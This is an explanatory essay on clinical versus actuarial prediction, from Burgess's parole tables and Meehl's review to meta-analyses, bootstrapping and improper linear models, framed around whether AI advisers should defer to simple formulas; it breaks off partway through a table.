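# Should AI advisers defer to simple actuarial baselines where expert judgment underperforms?

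## The question and its terms

Clinical versus statistical prediction is an old dispute in psychology, medicine and criminology over how to forecast what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, an experienced professional weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the same evidence in the same way every time. For many repeated predictions, such as whether a parolee will violate parole or a patient will relapse, simple formulas have done as well as the professionals or better. People now bring such predictions to AI advisers, which are systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text). An AI adviser can run the formula, tell the user to rely on it, or override it with a different prediction. Which of these it should do, and when, depends on distinctions that researchers drew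 long before such systems existed, most of which already matter in the earliest study of clinical versus statistical prediction.

### Burgess's parole score

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, 1,000 from each. He took 21 factors from the official files, including the offense, previous criminal record, age, work record and punishments in prison, and scored each man 0 or 1 on every factor. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) illustrates the scoring with the work record at Joliet prison. Of all the Joliet men, 28.4 percent violated parole. The rate was 44.4 percent among men with no work record, 30.3 percent among casual workers, 24.3 percent among irregular workers and 12.2 percent among regular workers. Men with regular or irregular work therefore scored 1, because their groups violated parole less often than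 the Joliet men as a whole, and men with casual work or none scored 0. Burgess then added up each man's scores, weighting all factors equally.

Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the resulting violation rates for 1,000 men, which work out to these numbers of violators:

| Points | Men | Violators | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
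| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists had also classed the men as likely to violate, unlikely to violate or doubtful. Comparing the men's scores with these judgments requires a cut-off, and accounts of the study differ because they use different ones. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, counts ten points or more as a prediction of success. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces other figures that fit a cut-off of seven. They come from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book set the terms of the debate.

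| Predictor | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Score, cut-off at 10 | 86% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off at 7 | 76% | 69% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

With the cut-off at ten, the score matches or beats both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. With the cut-off at seven, it does somewhat worse than they do on successes and much better on violations. The psychiatrists also had an easier task, since they could answer "doubtful", while the score had to make a prediction for all 1,000 men. Nobody can now tell how often the psychiatrists gave that answer.

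Burgess worked out the score's points from the same men on whom he then checked them, which inflates its apparent accuracy. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, consider the effect negligible because the sample was large and Burgess did not try to find the best weights. But they also say that expert opinion determined the favorable factors, whereas according to Vold the men's own outcomes decided who got a point, so some inflation probably remains. Still, well over a hundred later comparisons have mostly had the same result.

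The choice of cut-off determines how many errors of each kind the score makes. At ten points, it marks 397 men as failures, 195 of whom kept their parole. At seven, it marks only 110 as failures, 34 of them wrongly, but it passes 209 men who went on to violate, compared with 83 at ten. The score alone cannot determine which cut-off is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to release a man who violates than to hold one who would not have.

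### Rules, judgment and baselines

Burgess's score is a mechanical rule, meaning a fixed procedure that turns the same inputs into the same prediction, whoever applies it. Grove and Meehl's test for such a procedure is that its predictions be "precisely reproducible". The predictions need not be good or come from data. Recht's example is eligibility for a tax credit, which is decided by a hard income threshold without reference to past cases. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose predictions come from the recorded outcomes of past cases. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, quotes Meehl's term for the number such a rule yields, "an empirically determined relative frequency". Burgess's score is both mechanical and actuarial, since a clerk can add up a man's points, find the row for that total and read off how often such men violated parole.

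The psychiatrists used holistic judgment, meaning that they combined the information informally, in their heads. Earlier researchers called this "clinical judgment", but the term covers parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors.

A baseline is the simple prediction that a more elaborate method must improve on to be worth using. The simplest baseline is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the group to which the case belongs. A method can predict better than experts do without being accurate. In Burgess's table, 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so predicting success for every man would have been right 715 times. Burgess's score is right 722 times with the cut-off at ten and 757 times with the cut-off at seven. For yes-or-no predictions, it barely improves on the blanket guess. Schuessler reports much the same of its successors, with an average reduction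 in errors against the blanket guess of 16 percent across 22 published parole tables.

A man's base rate depends on which group, or reference class, is used to calculate it. Take a Joliet parolee with a regular work record but only six points. The violation rate is 28.4 percent among Joliet parolees, 12.2 percent among regular workers, and 67.1 percent among men with five or six points. Grove and Meehl concede that choosing the reference class is a real problem. Narrower classes use more of what is known about the man, but they contain fewer men from whom to estimate a rate (the bottom row of the table has 25).

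The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a group's rate does not give the probability for any one member. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not therefore have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he is certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on his own life. Recht contrasts this with a reply from the epidemiologist Bradford Hill. If patients were too different from one another for statistics to apply, a doctor could not learn from earlier patients either, and would have no basis for choosing a treatment. Hill seems right that experts also generalize from past cases, but his argument does not show that a given actuarial table is based on the right ones.

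### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl separated gathering the facts about a case from combining them into a prediction, two jobs that a professional usually does together. His argument concerned only the combining. A formula can use a test score or a date of birth, but also a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" or a skilled clinician's rating. Someone still has to produce the note or the rating, and that may take years of training.

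*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Hillel Einhorn that clearly separates the job of making observations from the job of combining them. Pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features they considered relevant and on overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival modestly. The pathologists had therefore seen something useful in the slides that their overall ratings failed to capture.

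Pollock's extracts from Meehl include a starker example. Skilled readers of case records rated several fairly complex factors from initial interviews, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. The same readers' direct yes-or-no predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

The line between the jobs is less clear than these studies make it look. Vold complained that Burgess's factor "social type" had subclasses such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard and gangster, and that one man could easily be all of them. A second coder might well have put him in a different subclass and changed his score. The rule was mechanical only after somebody had filled in the form. Dawes and colleagues raise a related puzzle about ratings of the overall impression a case makes. Such a rating can be one more input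 to a formula, but the expert has arguably already combined the information in making it.

### Meehl's question

These distinctions allowed Meehl to ask an answerable question. In Recht's restatement, it is whether actuarial rules or holistic judgments predict the future more accurately when a problem has a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data suited to it.

"Few outcomes" limits the question to predictions such as whether someone will violate parole. It excludes open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient, for which Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable. Both sides must have the same data so that the comparison is between ways of combining it. Researchers have often broken this requirement, usually in the experts' favor, by letting them interview the person or read a fuller file. Dawes and colleagues point out that a win for the formula under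 those conditions is even stronger evidence for it, whereas a win for the expert is ambiguous, because the extra facts might have helped the formula just as much.

Finally, accuracy means average success over many cases. Experts tend to resist this definition because their best moments come in individual cases, as when they notice a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take as input (a "broken-leg case", after an example of Meehl's). Meehl accepted that this happens and insisted only that someone count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such a case.

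Grove and Meehl argue that the common advice to use both methods fails when the methods give different predictions. In their example, an equation predicts that a dental school applicant will succeed, while the dean's committee predicts failure. The school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so it has to choose which prediction to follow.

### Three measures of accuracy

Hit rates like Burgess's lose information, since a man with a 34 percent chance of violating is counted the same as one with a 2 percent chance. Comparisons that involve probabilities mostly use three other measures.

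Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Burgess's table is calibrated by construction for the men in it, so it has to be tested on the next group. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, reported that violations at one Illinois institution ran 18.8 percent below the table's forecast, even after a correction for the parole board's preference for good risks. The table's probabilities had therefore become too high. Burgess attributed much of the difference to better supervision.

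Calibration alone is cheap, however. Someone who gives every man the base rate of 28.5 percent is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 cases and cannot tell any two of them apart. The Brier score penalizes that as well. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

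Lower scores are better. Of the 25 men with two to four points, 19 violated parole. A forecast of 0.76 for each man scores (0.76 − 1)² = 0.0576 for every violator and (0.76 − 0)² = 0.5776 for each of the other six, an average of about 0.18. A confident forecast of 1 for all 25 scores 0 for each violator and 1 for each of the other six, an average of 0.24. The group's actual rate gives the lowest average of any single forecast applied to all 25, as Recht shows in general for this score.

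Across the whole table, predicting the base rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.204, while predicting each row's own rate gives 0.158. By this measure, Burgess's score is clearly better than the blanket guess, although it made barely more correct predictions. This comparison again uses the same men he used to build the score.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance. For Burgess's table, where violators are the positive cases, AUROC is about 0.79, counting ties as half. AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving every probability in the table would make the forecasts badly wrong but leave AUROC unchanged.

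### Where an AI adviser fits

An AI adviser's free-form verdicts are holistic judgment in the terms of the older debate. Although software produces them, they do not meet the definition of a mechanical rule's output. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, usually drawing each piece at random from the more likely continuations, so the same question can produce different verdicts on different occasions. The verdict may also change if a parole file presents its facts in another order or ends with the officer's own hunch. Two officers who each describe the same man to a chatbot may therefore get different answers, whereas two clerks who apply Burgess's table to the same completed form will get the same number.

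An engineer could remove the variation by fixing the model version, the prompt and the random draw. The system would then pass the reproducibility test and count as a mechanical rule, but that alone would not make it an actuarial one. Like any other rule, it would need a track record.

Suppose an officer gives an AI adviser the file of a man with six points. The adviser can apply the rule by counting the points, finding the row and reporting 67 percent. It can recommend the rule, even without having the table, by advising the officer to rely on the table rather than on anyone's impression of the man. Or it can override the rule and forecast success, perhaps because a letter in the file promises the man a steady job. Within one conversation, an adviser might apply the rule correctly and then override the result, or recommend actuarial methods in general and then endorse the officer's hunch.

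An adviser defers to a rule when it recommends the rule's output even when its own judgment of the case differs. Agreement with a rule is therefore poor evidence of deference, because the adviser may have reached the same conclusion on its own.

Burgess himself did not want full deference. Illinois began using prediction tables in 1933, and three years later Burgess warned that the forecast fails in its purpose "if it is used too mechanically". Parole board members also had a psychiatrist's report, the prisoner's criminal history, details of his job and home arrangements, and a hearing with him, and Burgess expected them to use their judgment. He did not report how often they were right to depart from the table.

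Anyone who designs or consults an AI adviser faces the same gap. The question concerns repeated predictions with few possible outcomes, where somebody has checked a rule against outcomes in similar cases and holistic judgment has not beaten that rule on average. If an AI adviser reads a case differently from the rule, should it still give the rule's output as its recommendation? And what would it have to know about the case or the rule for its overrides to improve the predictions on average?

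## Seventy years of comparisons between experts and formulas

### Meehl's 1954 review

Burgess's parole study was one of about 20 comparisons that Meehl reviewed in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. The count in Pollock's extracts is 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one applies the conditions of Meehl's question. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as accurate as the experts' or more accurate. The exception was a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, which Grove and Meehl later reclassified as a tie because its test statistics were too high.

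Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota illustrates the method. A clerk predicted each student's first-quarter grades by putting their high-school rank and college aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counselors, four with doctorates, predicted the same grades using those two numbers, several more test scores, interest and personality inventories, an eight-page form the student had filled in, a preliminary interviewer's notes and their own interview with the student.

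The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counselors. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between predictions and outcomes, and 0 means none.) In 1954, Meehl found no significant difference between the methods. Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant, but with only 73 men, the earlier conclusion seems safer. Either way, the counselors did not beat the clerk, even with interviews and extra paperwork.

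A larger study by Melton had 14 counselors, all graduate students, forecast the first-year grades of 543 freshmen after interviewing them for up to an hour. A two-variable equation made smaller errors on average. Eleven counselors did worse than the equation, and three did better, though not significantly. When counselors knew the equation's forecast before making their own, their adjustments tended to make it less accurate, but this difference was only of borderline significance. The actuarial table still helped the weaker counselors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they had it. An AI adviser that can see and change a rule's output is in a similar position to those counselors.

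The widest gap came from Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale had 30 items that psychiatric staff rated from a patient's history and examination. Some were nearly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman weighted the items using judgment informed by earlier research. Grove and Meehl reproduce the hit rates for five grades of outcome, from full remission to no improvement. Across all 343 patients, those rates come to about 81 percent for the scale and 45 percent for the psychiatrists' prognoses.

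Meehl drew a fairly cautious conclusion. Apart from one study, the comparisons covered only three kinds of outcome: success in training or schooling, reoffending, and recovery from a major psychosis. Sarbin had already generalized further, which Meehl thought the evidence did not yet justify.

### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

The book led to many new comparisons. Grove and Meehl's impression is that the actuarial method did significantly better in about three fifths of the studies from the following decades and about equally well in the rest. Dawes, Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a wider scientific audience with *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1989.

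Counting significant results is a crude way to summarize a literature, because significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference. A meta-analysis instead converts every study's result to a common scale. The best-known one on this question is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). Grove and Meehl had described its methods and main results four years earlier.

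It included English-language studies since the 1920s on predicting human behavior or something related to health, such as a diagnosis or the response to a treatment. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human judge and one mechanical rule. The rules ranged from a single cut-off on one variable to early artificial intelligence programs, and did not have to be actuarial. The judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to medical subspecialists.

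The researchers left out studies in which the experts and the rule made predictions about different people, because one might have had easier cases. For the same reason, they left out comparisons in which the experts could decline to answer but the rule could not, unless an answer of "maybe" clearly meant a middling probability. They also required that both sides have the same information or that one side have everything the other had and more. The experts had more information in a majority of the studies, and the rule never did.

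The search produced 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons, because many studies tested several judges or several rules. To stop the larger studies from dominating, the researchers took the median difference within each study as its result. They expressed differences in hit rates on an arcsine scale, which makes chance variation about equally large at high and low hit rates. If the rule is right with frequency $p_r$ and the expert with frequency $p_e$, the difference is

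$$d = \arcsin\sqrt{p_r} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_e}$$

A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a hit rate of 60 percent against 50 percent, or about 87 percent against 80. For correlations, which need a different transformation, it corresponds to 0.57 against 0.50. Grove and Meehl counted any smaller difference as a tie.

By that standard, 64 studies favored the rule, 64 were ties and 8 favored the expert. If the two methods were equally good, the 72 studies that were not ties should have split about evenly. The researchers had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had no subject or type of judge in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts' additional information.

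Published summaries of these results give different percentages. The counts of 64, 64 and 8 studies come to 47, 47 and 6 percent. Recht gives 46, 48 and less than 6 percent, which would fit counts of 63, 65 and 8, so one study seems to have moved from the first group to the second. In the abstract of their 2000 paper, Grove and colleagues report that the rule was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and the expert in 6 to 16 percent, depending on the analysis. The 47 and 6 percent match the count by study medians, while the 33 and 16 percent come from other analyses of the same studies. Even if the 33 and 16 percent came from a single analysis, the rule would still have been substantially better about twice as often as the expert.

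Recht also describes the threshold for a win as roughly five percentage points, rather than the ten in Grove and Meehl's account. His figure may come from a version of the arcsine scale that some researchers use, which is twice as large, so that 0.1 means about five points near the middle of the range. A study in which the rule was right 58 percent of the time and the expert 50 percent would be a tie under Grove and Meehl's threshold but a win for the rule under Recht's.

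Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at "about 10%". Where an expert is right 60 times in 100, a rule would be right 66 times if that figure is a relative gain, or 70 times if it means percentage points. Either difference is small in a single case, but it would prevent many errors for a parole board or a hospital that makes thousands of predictions a year.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006. It covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and reached much the same result. Across the 48 comparisons in its most stringent set, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate. Recht reports that 52 percent of these comparisons favored the statistical method, 38 percent were about equal and 10 percent favored the clinician. The two meta-analyses drew on much the same literature, so their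 agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on one team's choices.

### Hiring and admissions

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, asked the same question in 2013 about employees and students. They found 25 samples in 17 studies. The experts generally knew the job and the organization, had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often had more. The results are correlations between the predictions and later outcomes:

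| Outcome | Samples | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new applicants | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The two formula columns differ because of shrinkage, the drop in accuracy when a formula is applied to people other than those whose outcomes set its weights. The "ideal weights" column gives the formulas' estimated accuracy if researchers had enough data to find the best weights. The "new applicants" column gives the estimated accuracy of the weights from the original, often small, samples when applied to new people. Kuncel and colleagues treat these as upper and lower bounds on accuracy for an organization that keeps refining its formula.

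With ideal weights, the formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50 percent higher than the experts', and with new applicants it is still about 40 percent higher. Suppose that half of all applicants would do the job well, that the employer hires the top 30 percent, and that predictions and performance follow normal distributions. If the employer hired by lottery, 50 percent of hires would do the job well, compared with about 63 percent using the experts' holistic judgment and about 71 percent using the formula, or 69 percent using the formula's lower correlation for new applicants.

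For job advancement and for the mixed group of other academic outcomes, the formula's advantage disappears on the stricter estimate. The tie for other academic outcomes depends heavily on one study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome and the formula 0.54. Without that study, the experts' average for those outcomes would fall from 0.46 to about 0.38. In the other 24 of the 25 samples, the formula had the higher correlation before any correction for shrinkage.

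### What affected the gap

Grove and colleagues found that formulas' advantage over human judges held regardless of the judges' profession or experience, the task, or the kind of data. Grove and Meehl add that years of professional education made no real difference either. In most of the studies, the judges had more information than the formula and still seldom beat it.

Interviews were the exception, because clinical predictions did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included a clinical interview. This finding concerns the gap between the two methods, so it does not prove that interviewing someone makes an expert less accurate. But it is evidence against the common belief that an hour of conversation gives an expert a decisive advantage over a form. So are the results of Sarbin and Melton, whose counselors had interviewed every student.

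The type of rule mattered somewhat. Weighted linear formulas, which multiply each factor by a number and add up the results, did best, ahead of plain unweighted sums. Almost all of the apparent advantage of more elaborate formulas, in which one factor changes the effect of another, came from a single study, in which Lewis Goldberg tried an extremely large number of schemes for reading a personality questionnaire. Without that study, the gain was about two percentage points.

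### Criticisms

Some early studies tested formulas on the same people whose outcomes had supplied the weights, which can overstate how well the formulas would predict outcomes for new people. Meehl acknowledged this in 1954, but noted that only seven of the multivariable studies had used efficient statistical methods to find their weights. The other eight had set them by judgment or other crude methods, which put the formula at a disadvantage. Sarbin and Melton had avoided the problem by taking their equations from earlier students. The problem is more serious in hiring studies. In one sample of only 35 people in Kuncel's collection, a formula using at least six kinds of predictor reached a correlation of 0.78 with job performance, compared with 0.35 for the assessors. The formula is unlikely to do as well with another 35 people. When the estimates are corrected to apply to new applicants,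 formulas keep their advantage in predicting job performance but lose it in predicting advancement.

Another complaint is that the experts were not very expert. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, the judge was a Bavarian physician about whom nothing else was reported, and Meehl remarked that his guesses were hardly a fair sample of clinical skill. The later finding that experience and training made little difference partly answers this complaint, but it leaves open whether a few exceptional people can beat the formula. Only five of the studies scored the experts separately. In one of them, three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard predicted the grades of 100 students. One of the three did slightly better than the equation, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Because the best judge in a group may just have been lucky, a fair test would have to score that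 person again on new cases.

Grove and Meehl imagine that 20 studies have tested 100 clinicians and that one or two of the clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has never tracked his or her own accuracy, they argue, has no good reason to believe that he or she is in the top 1 percent. The same applies to an AI adviser that nobody has tested on the task.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's notes on the debate, raises a different doubt. People often judge well in their natural surroundings, and an experiment that hands them a list of factors may deprive them of what they rely on, which they may not be able to identify themselves. The proper test would compare a model with experts' normal judgments in a representative sample of real cases. Several of the older studies come close. Wittman took the psychiatrists' prognoses from diagnostic conferences held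 before treatment, and Sarbin's counselors met the students they made predictions about. But the meta-analyses mostly dealt with how many test scores the experts received, which is easier to establish than whether the conditions were natural.

A subtler problem arises when the expert's judgment influences the outcome used to test it. In Wittman's study, a staff meeting decided how much each patient had improved, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognoses affected those decisions. That would have raised the psychiatrists' hit rate, so it cannot explain why they did worse than the formula. Similarly, managers could promote people because assessors rated them highly, which might partly explain why the experts came closer to the formula in predicting advancement than in predicting job performance.

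Selection can also bias the comparison against experts. Researchers usually have later performance data only for the people an organization accepted. If the organization chose them largely on its assessors' overall ratings, their ratings will be similar, which weakens the correlation between ratings and performance. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this. They expected a correction to widen the formula's lead, but it could narrow the lead where the assessors' ratings had decided who got in.

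The expert and the formula tied in nearly half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl would favor the formula in these cases because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But Grove and Meehl also give an example where the expert is cheaper. In 1996 a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes. A tie also means that deferring to the formula loses no accuracy on average, but the expert and the formula may still go wrong on different people, and some combination might beat both.

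Finally, the comparisons cover only outcomes that a researcher can define in advance and score. This is true of all 136 studies, though they range more widely than Meehl's three outcomes and include medical diagnosis, violence, adjustment to military life and business failures. Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" for this reason. If we judge predictions by their average score, the best forecast for a group of similar cases depends only on how often the outcome actually occurs in that group. Statistical methods estimate that rate directly, so their success is unsurprising.

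The empirical results are still informative despite Recht's argument, which concerns the best prediction in hindsight. A real formula has to rely on past cases and may have poor weights. The experts in most studies also had facts that the formula lacked, so they could in principle have beaten even the best use of the formula's data. But these results cannot support claims about the open-ended questions that Meehl set aside.

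### The size and reach of the advantage

Together, the meta-analyses support an average gain in accuracy of roughly 10 percent from combining the evidence mechanically. In many studies the method makes little difference, in many others the formula is clearly better, and in a few the expert is better. The support is strongest for academic grades and job performance, where there are several direct comparisons and an allowance for shrinkage. Parole violation and psychiatric prognosis have been studied from the beginning. The evidence on performance in training also favors formulas, but Kuncel and colleagues had only two samples and 188 people. For job advancement, a formula fitted to a small sample may do no better than the assessors.

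The general pattern doesn't hold for every task, so an adviser that knows only the overall record can choose a formula where experts are more accurate. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies and found that, in the first 24 hours after admission, doctors were more accurate than scoring systems at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would die.

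## Why a simple formula can beat an expert

Formulas have usually matched or beaten experts despite using less information. Three common explanations are that experts apply their own reasoning inconsistently, that a formula can predict well without precise weights, and that researchers score the comparisons in a way that suits statistical methods. All three can be true, but they matter to different degrees for an AI adviser.

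### Inconsistent judgment

Experts who see the same case twice do not always judge it the same way. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, blames boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. This variation, which psychologists call noise, has nothing to do with the outcome, so it makes their predictions less accurate.

Researchers measure its cost with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot see the outcome in advance and has to infer it from cues, such as age or test scores. The researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the judge's ratings. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

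$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the ratings and the best linear formula for the ratings.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues ideally.
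- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the formulas omit.

Suppose a judge weights the cues ideally ($G = 1$) and knows nothing useful beyond them ($C = 0$). Suppose also that the outcome is only moderately predictable ($R_e = 0.47$) and the judge's consistency is $R_s = 0.7$. The judge's accuracy is then 0.47 × 0.7, or 0.33. A formula that applied the judge's own weights the same way every time would have $R_s = 1$ and an accuracy of 0.47. This improvement requires no new facts about the cases and no data on their outcomes.

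Goldberg built linear formulas to imitate 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis. He then checked both the formula and the psychologist against those diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. When he built each formula from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate 79 percent of the time. Researchers call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping", though statisticians use the word for something else.

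The result was surprising because clinicians believed that psychosis showed up in patterns across several scales, which a weighted sum would miss. But the average correlation with the diagnoses rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. The average psychologist had $G = 0.68$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$, with $R_e = 0.46$. With these values in the equation, perfect consistency raises the correlation by about 0.07, while losing whatever $C$ represents lowers it by about 0.05. A formula with weights fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so most of the psychologists' shortfall came from how they weighted the scales.

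"Consistency" is also a slightly misleading name for $R_s$. A judge who always reacted the same way to a particular combination of scores would also have an $R_s$ below 1, because a linear formula cannot reproduce such a reaction. Goldberg cites a decade of research in which linear formulas predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed. This suggests most of what the formulas miss is noise.

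Later meta-analyses confirm the general result. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 judgment tasks, most of them laboratory experiments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the models of the judges averaged 0.64, though the models' figure doesn't come from tests on new cases. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) leaves out studies in which judges could learn from feedback, since people rarely get it in real life. The models were ahead in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. Their lead was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero.

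Karelaia and Hogarth's averages suggest why replacing experts with models of themselves improves accuracy so little. Experts were about as consistent as novices (0.83 against 0.79), but their $C$ was much higher (0.17 against 0.03). According to the equation, perfect consistency would add about 0.09 to the experts' accuracy, and losing their additional knowledge would reduce it by about 0.06. For novices, the corresponding figures are 0.14 and 0.01. These calculations are rough because they treat averages over many tasks as if they described a single one, but the net gains of 0.03 and 0.13 are close to what Kaufmann and Wittmann found. Experts seem to know something that a linear formula doesn't capture, and a bootstrapping model discards that knowledge along with the noise.

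The equation also implies that a model cannot improve on a perfectly consistent judge. Four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's tasks were forecasts of temperature or precipitation, by two experts and two students. In all four, the models were exactly as accurate as the forecasters.

### Consistency with random weights

If consistency is valuable in itself, even a bad set of weights should do fairly well when someone applies it to every case. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. The outcome was a supervisor's rating of the candidate's later job performance.

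In one simulation, a computer drew seven positive weights at random and used them for every candidate. In another, it drew new weights for each candidate. It repeated both procedures 10,000 times in each of three samples, with these average correlations with job performance:

| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
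| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights in hindsight | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Changing the weights from one candidate to the next cut the correlation by about half. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77 percent of the simulations for Company A and in every simulation for Company B. At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as if they had weighted the seven qualities at random for each candidate.

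Some of this apparent inconsistency must be disagreement among psychologists who each had a fairly stable approach, because between 23 and 30 of them rated the candidates in each sample. They may also have deliberately changed the weights to suit different jobs, but if so, this did not make their predictions more accurate. The formulas used the psychologists' own ratings of the seven qualities, so the psychologists observed candidates well enough for a simple sum of their ratings to predict performance.

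### Approximate weights

Random weights work because the accuracy of a linear formula usually depends only slightly on its exact weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "proper" if a statistical procedure chose its weights to fit the outcomes as closely as possible. The weights in an "improper" model are set another way. They may be equal, drawn at random, or based on intuition or a judge's ratings. The variables must first be put on a common scale, or test scores in the hundreds would far outweigh grade averages between 3 and 4.

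One of Dawes's improper models predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In a sample of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. Among 27 people in another study, the difference correlated 0.40 with how happy they rated themselves. Harford (2026) points out in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that choosing the variables for such a model already takes some expertise. A model based on rainfall in Nigeria would be just as simple but wouldn't predict a couple's happiness.

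Dawes also compares several kinds of weights across five studies. The figures are correlations with the outcome:

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
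| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
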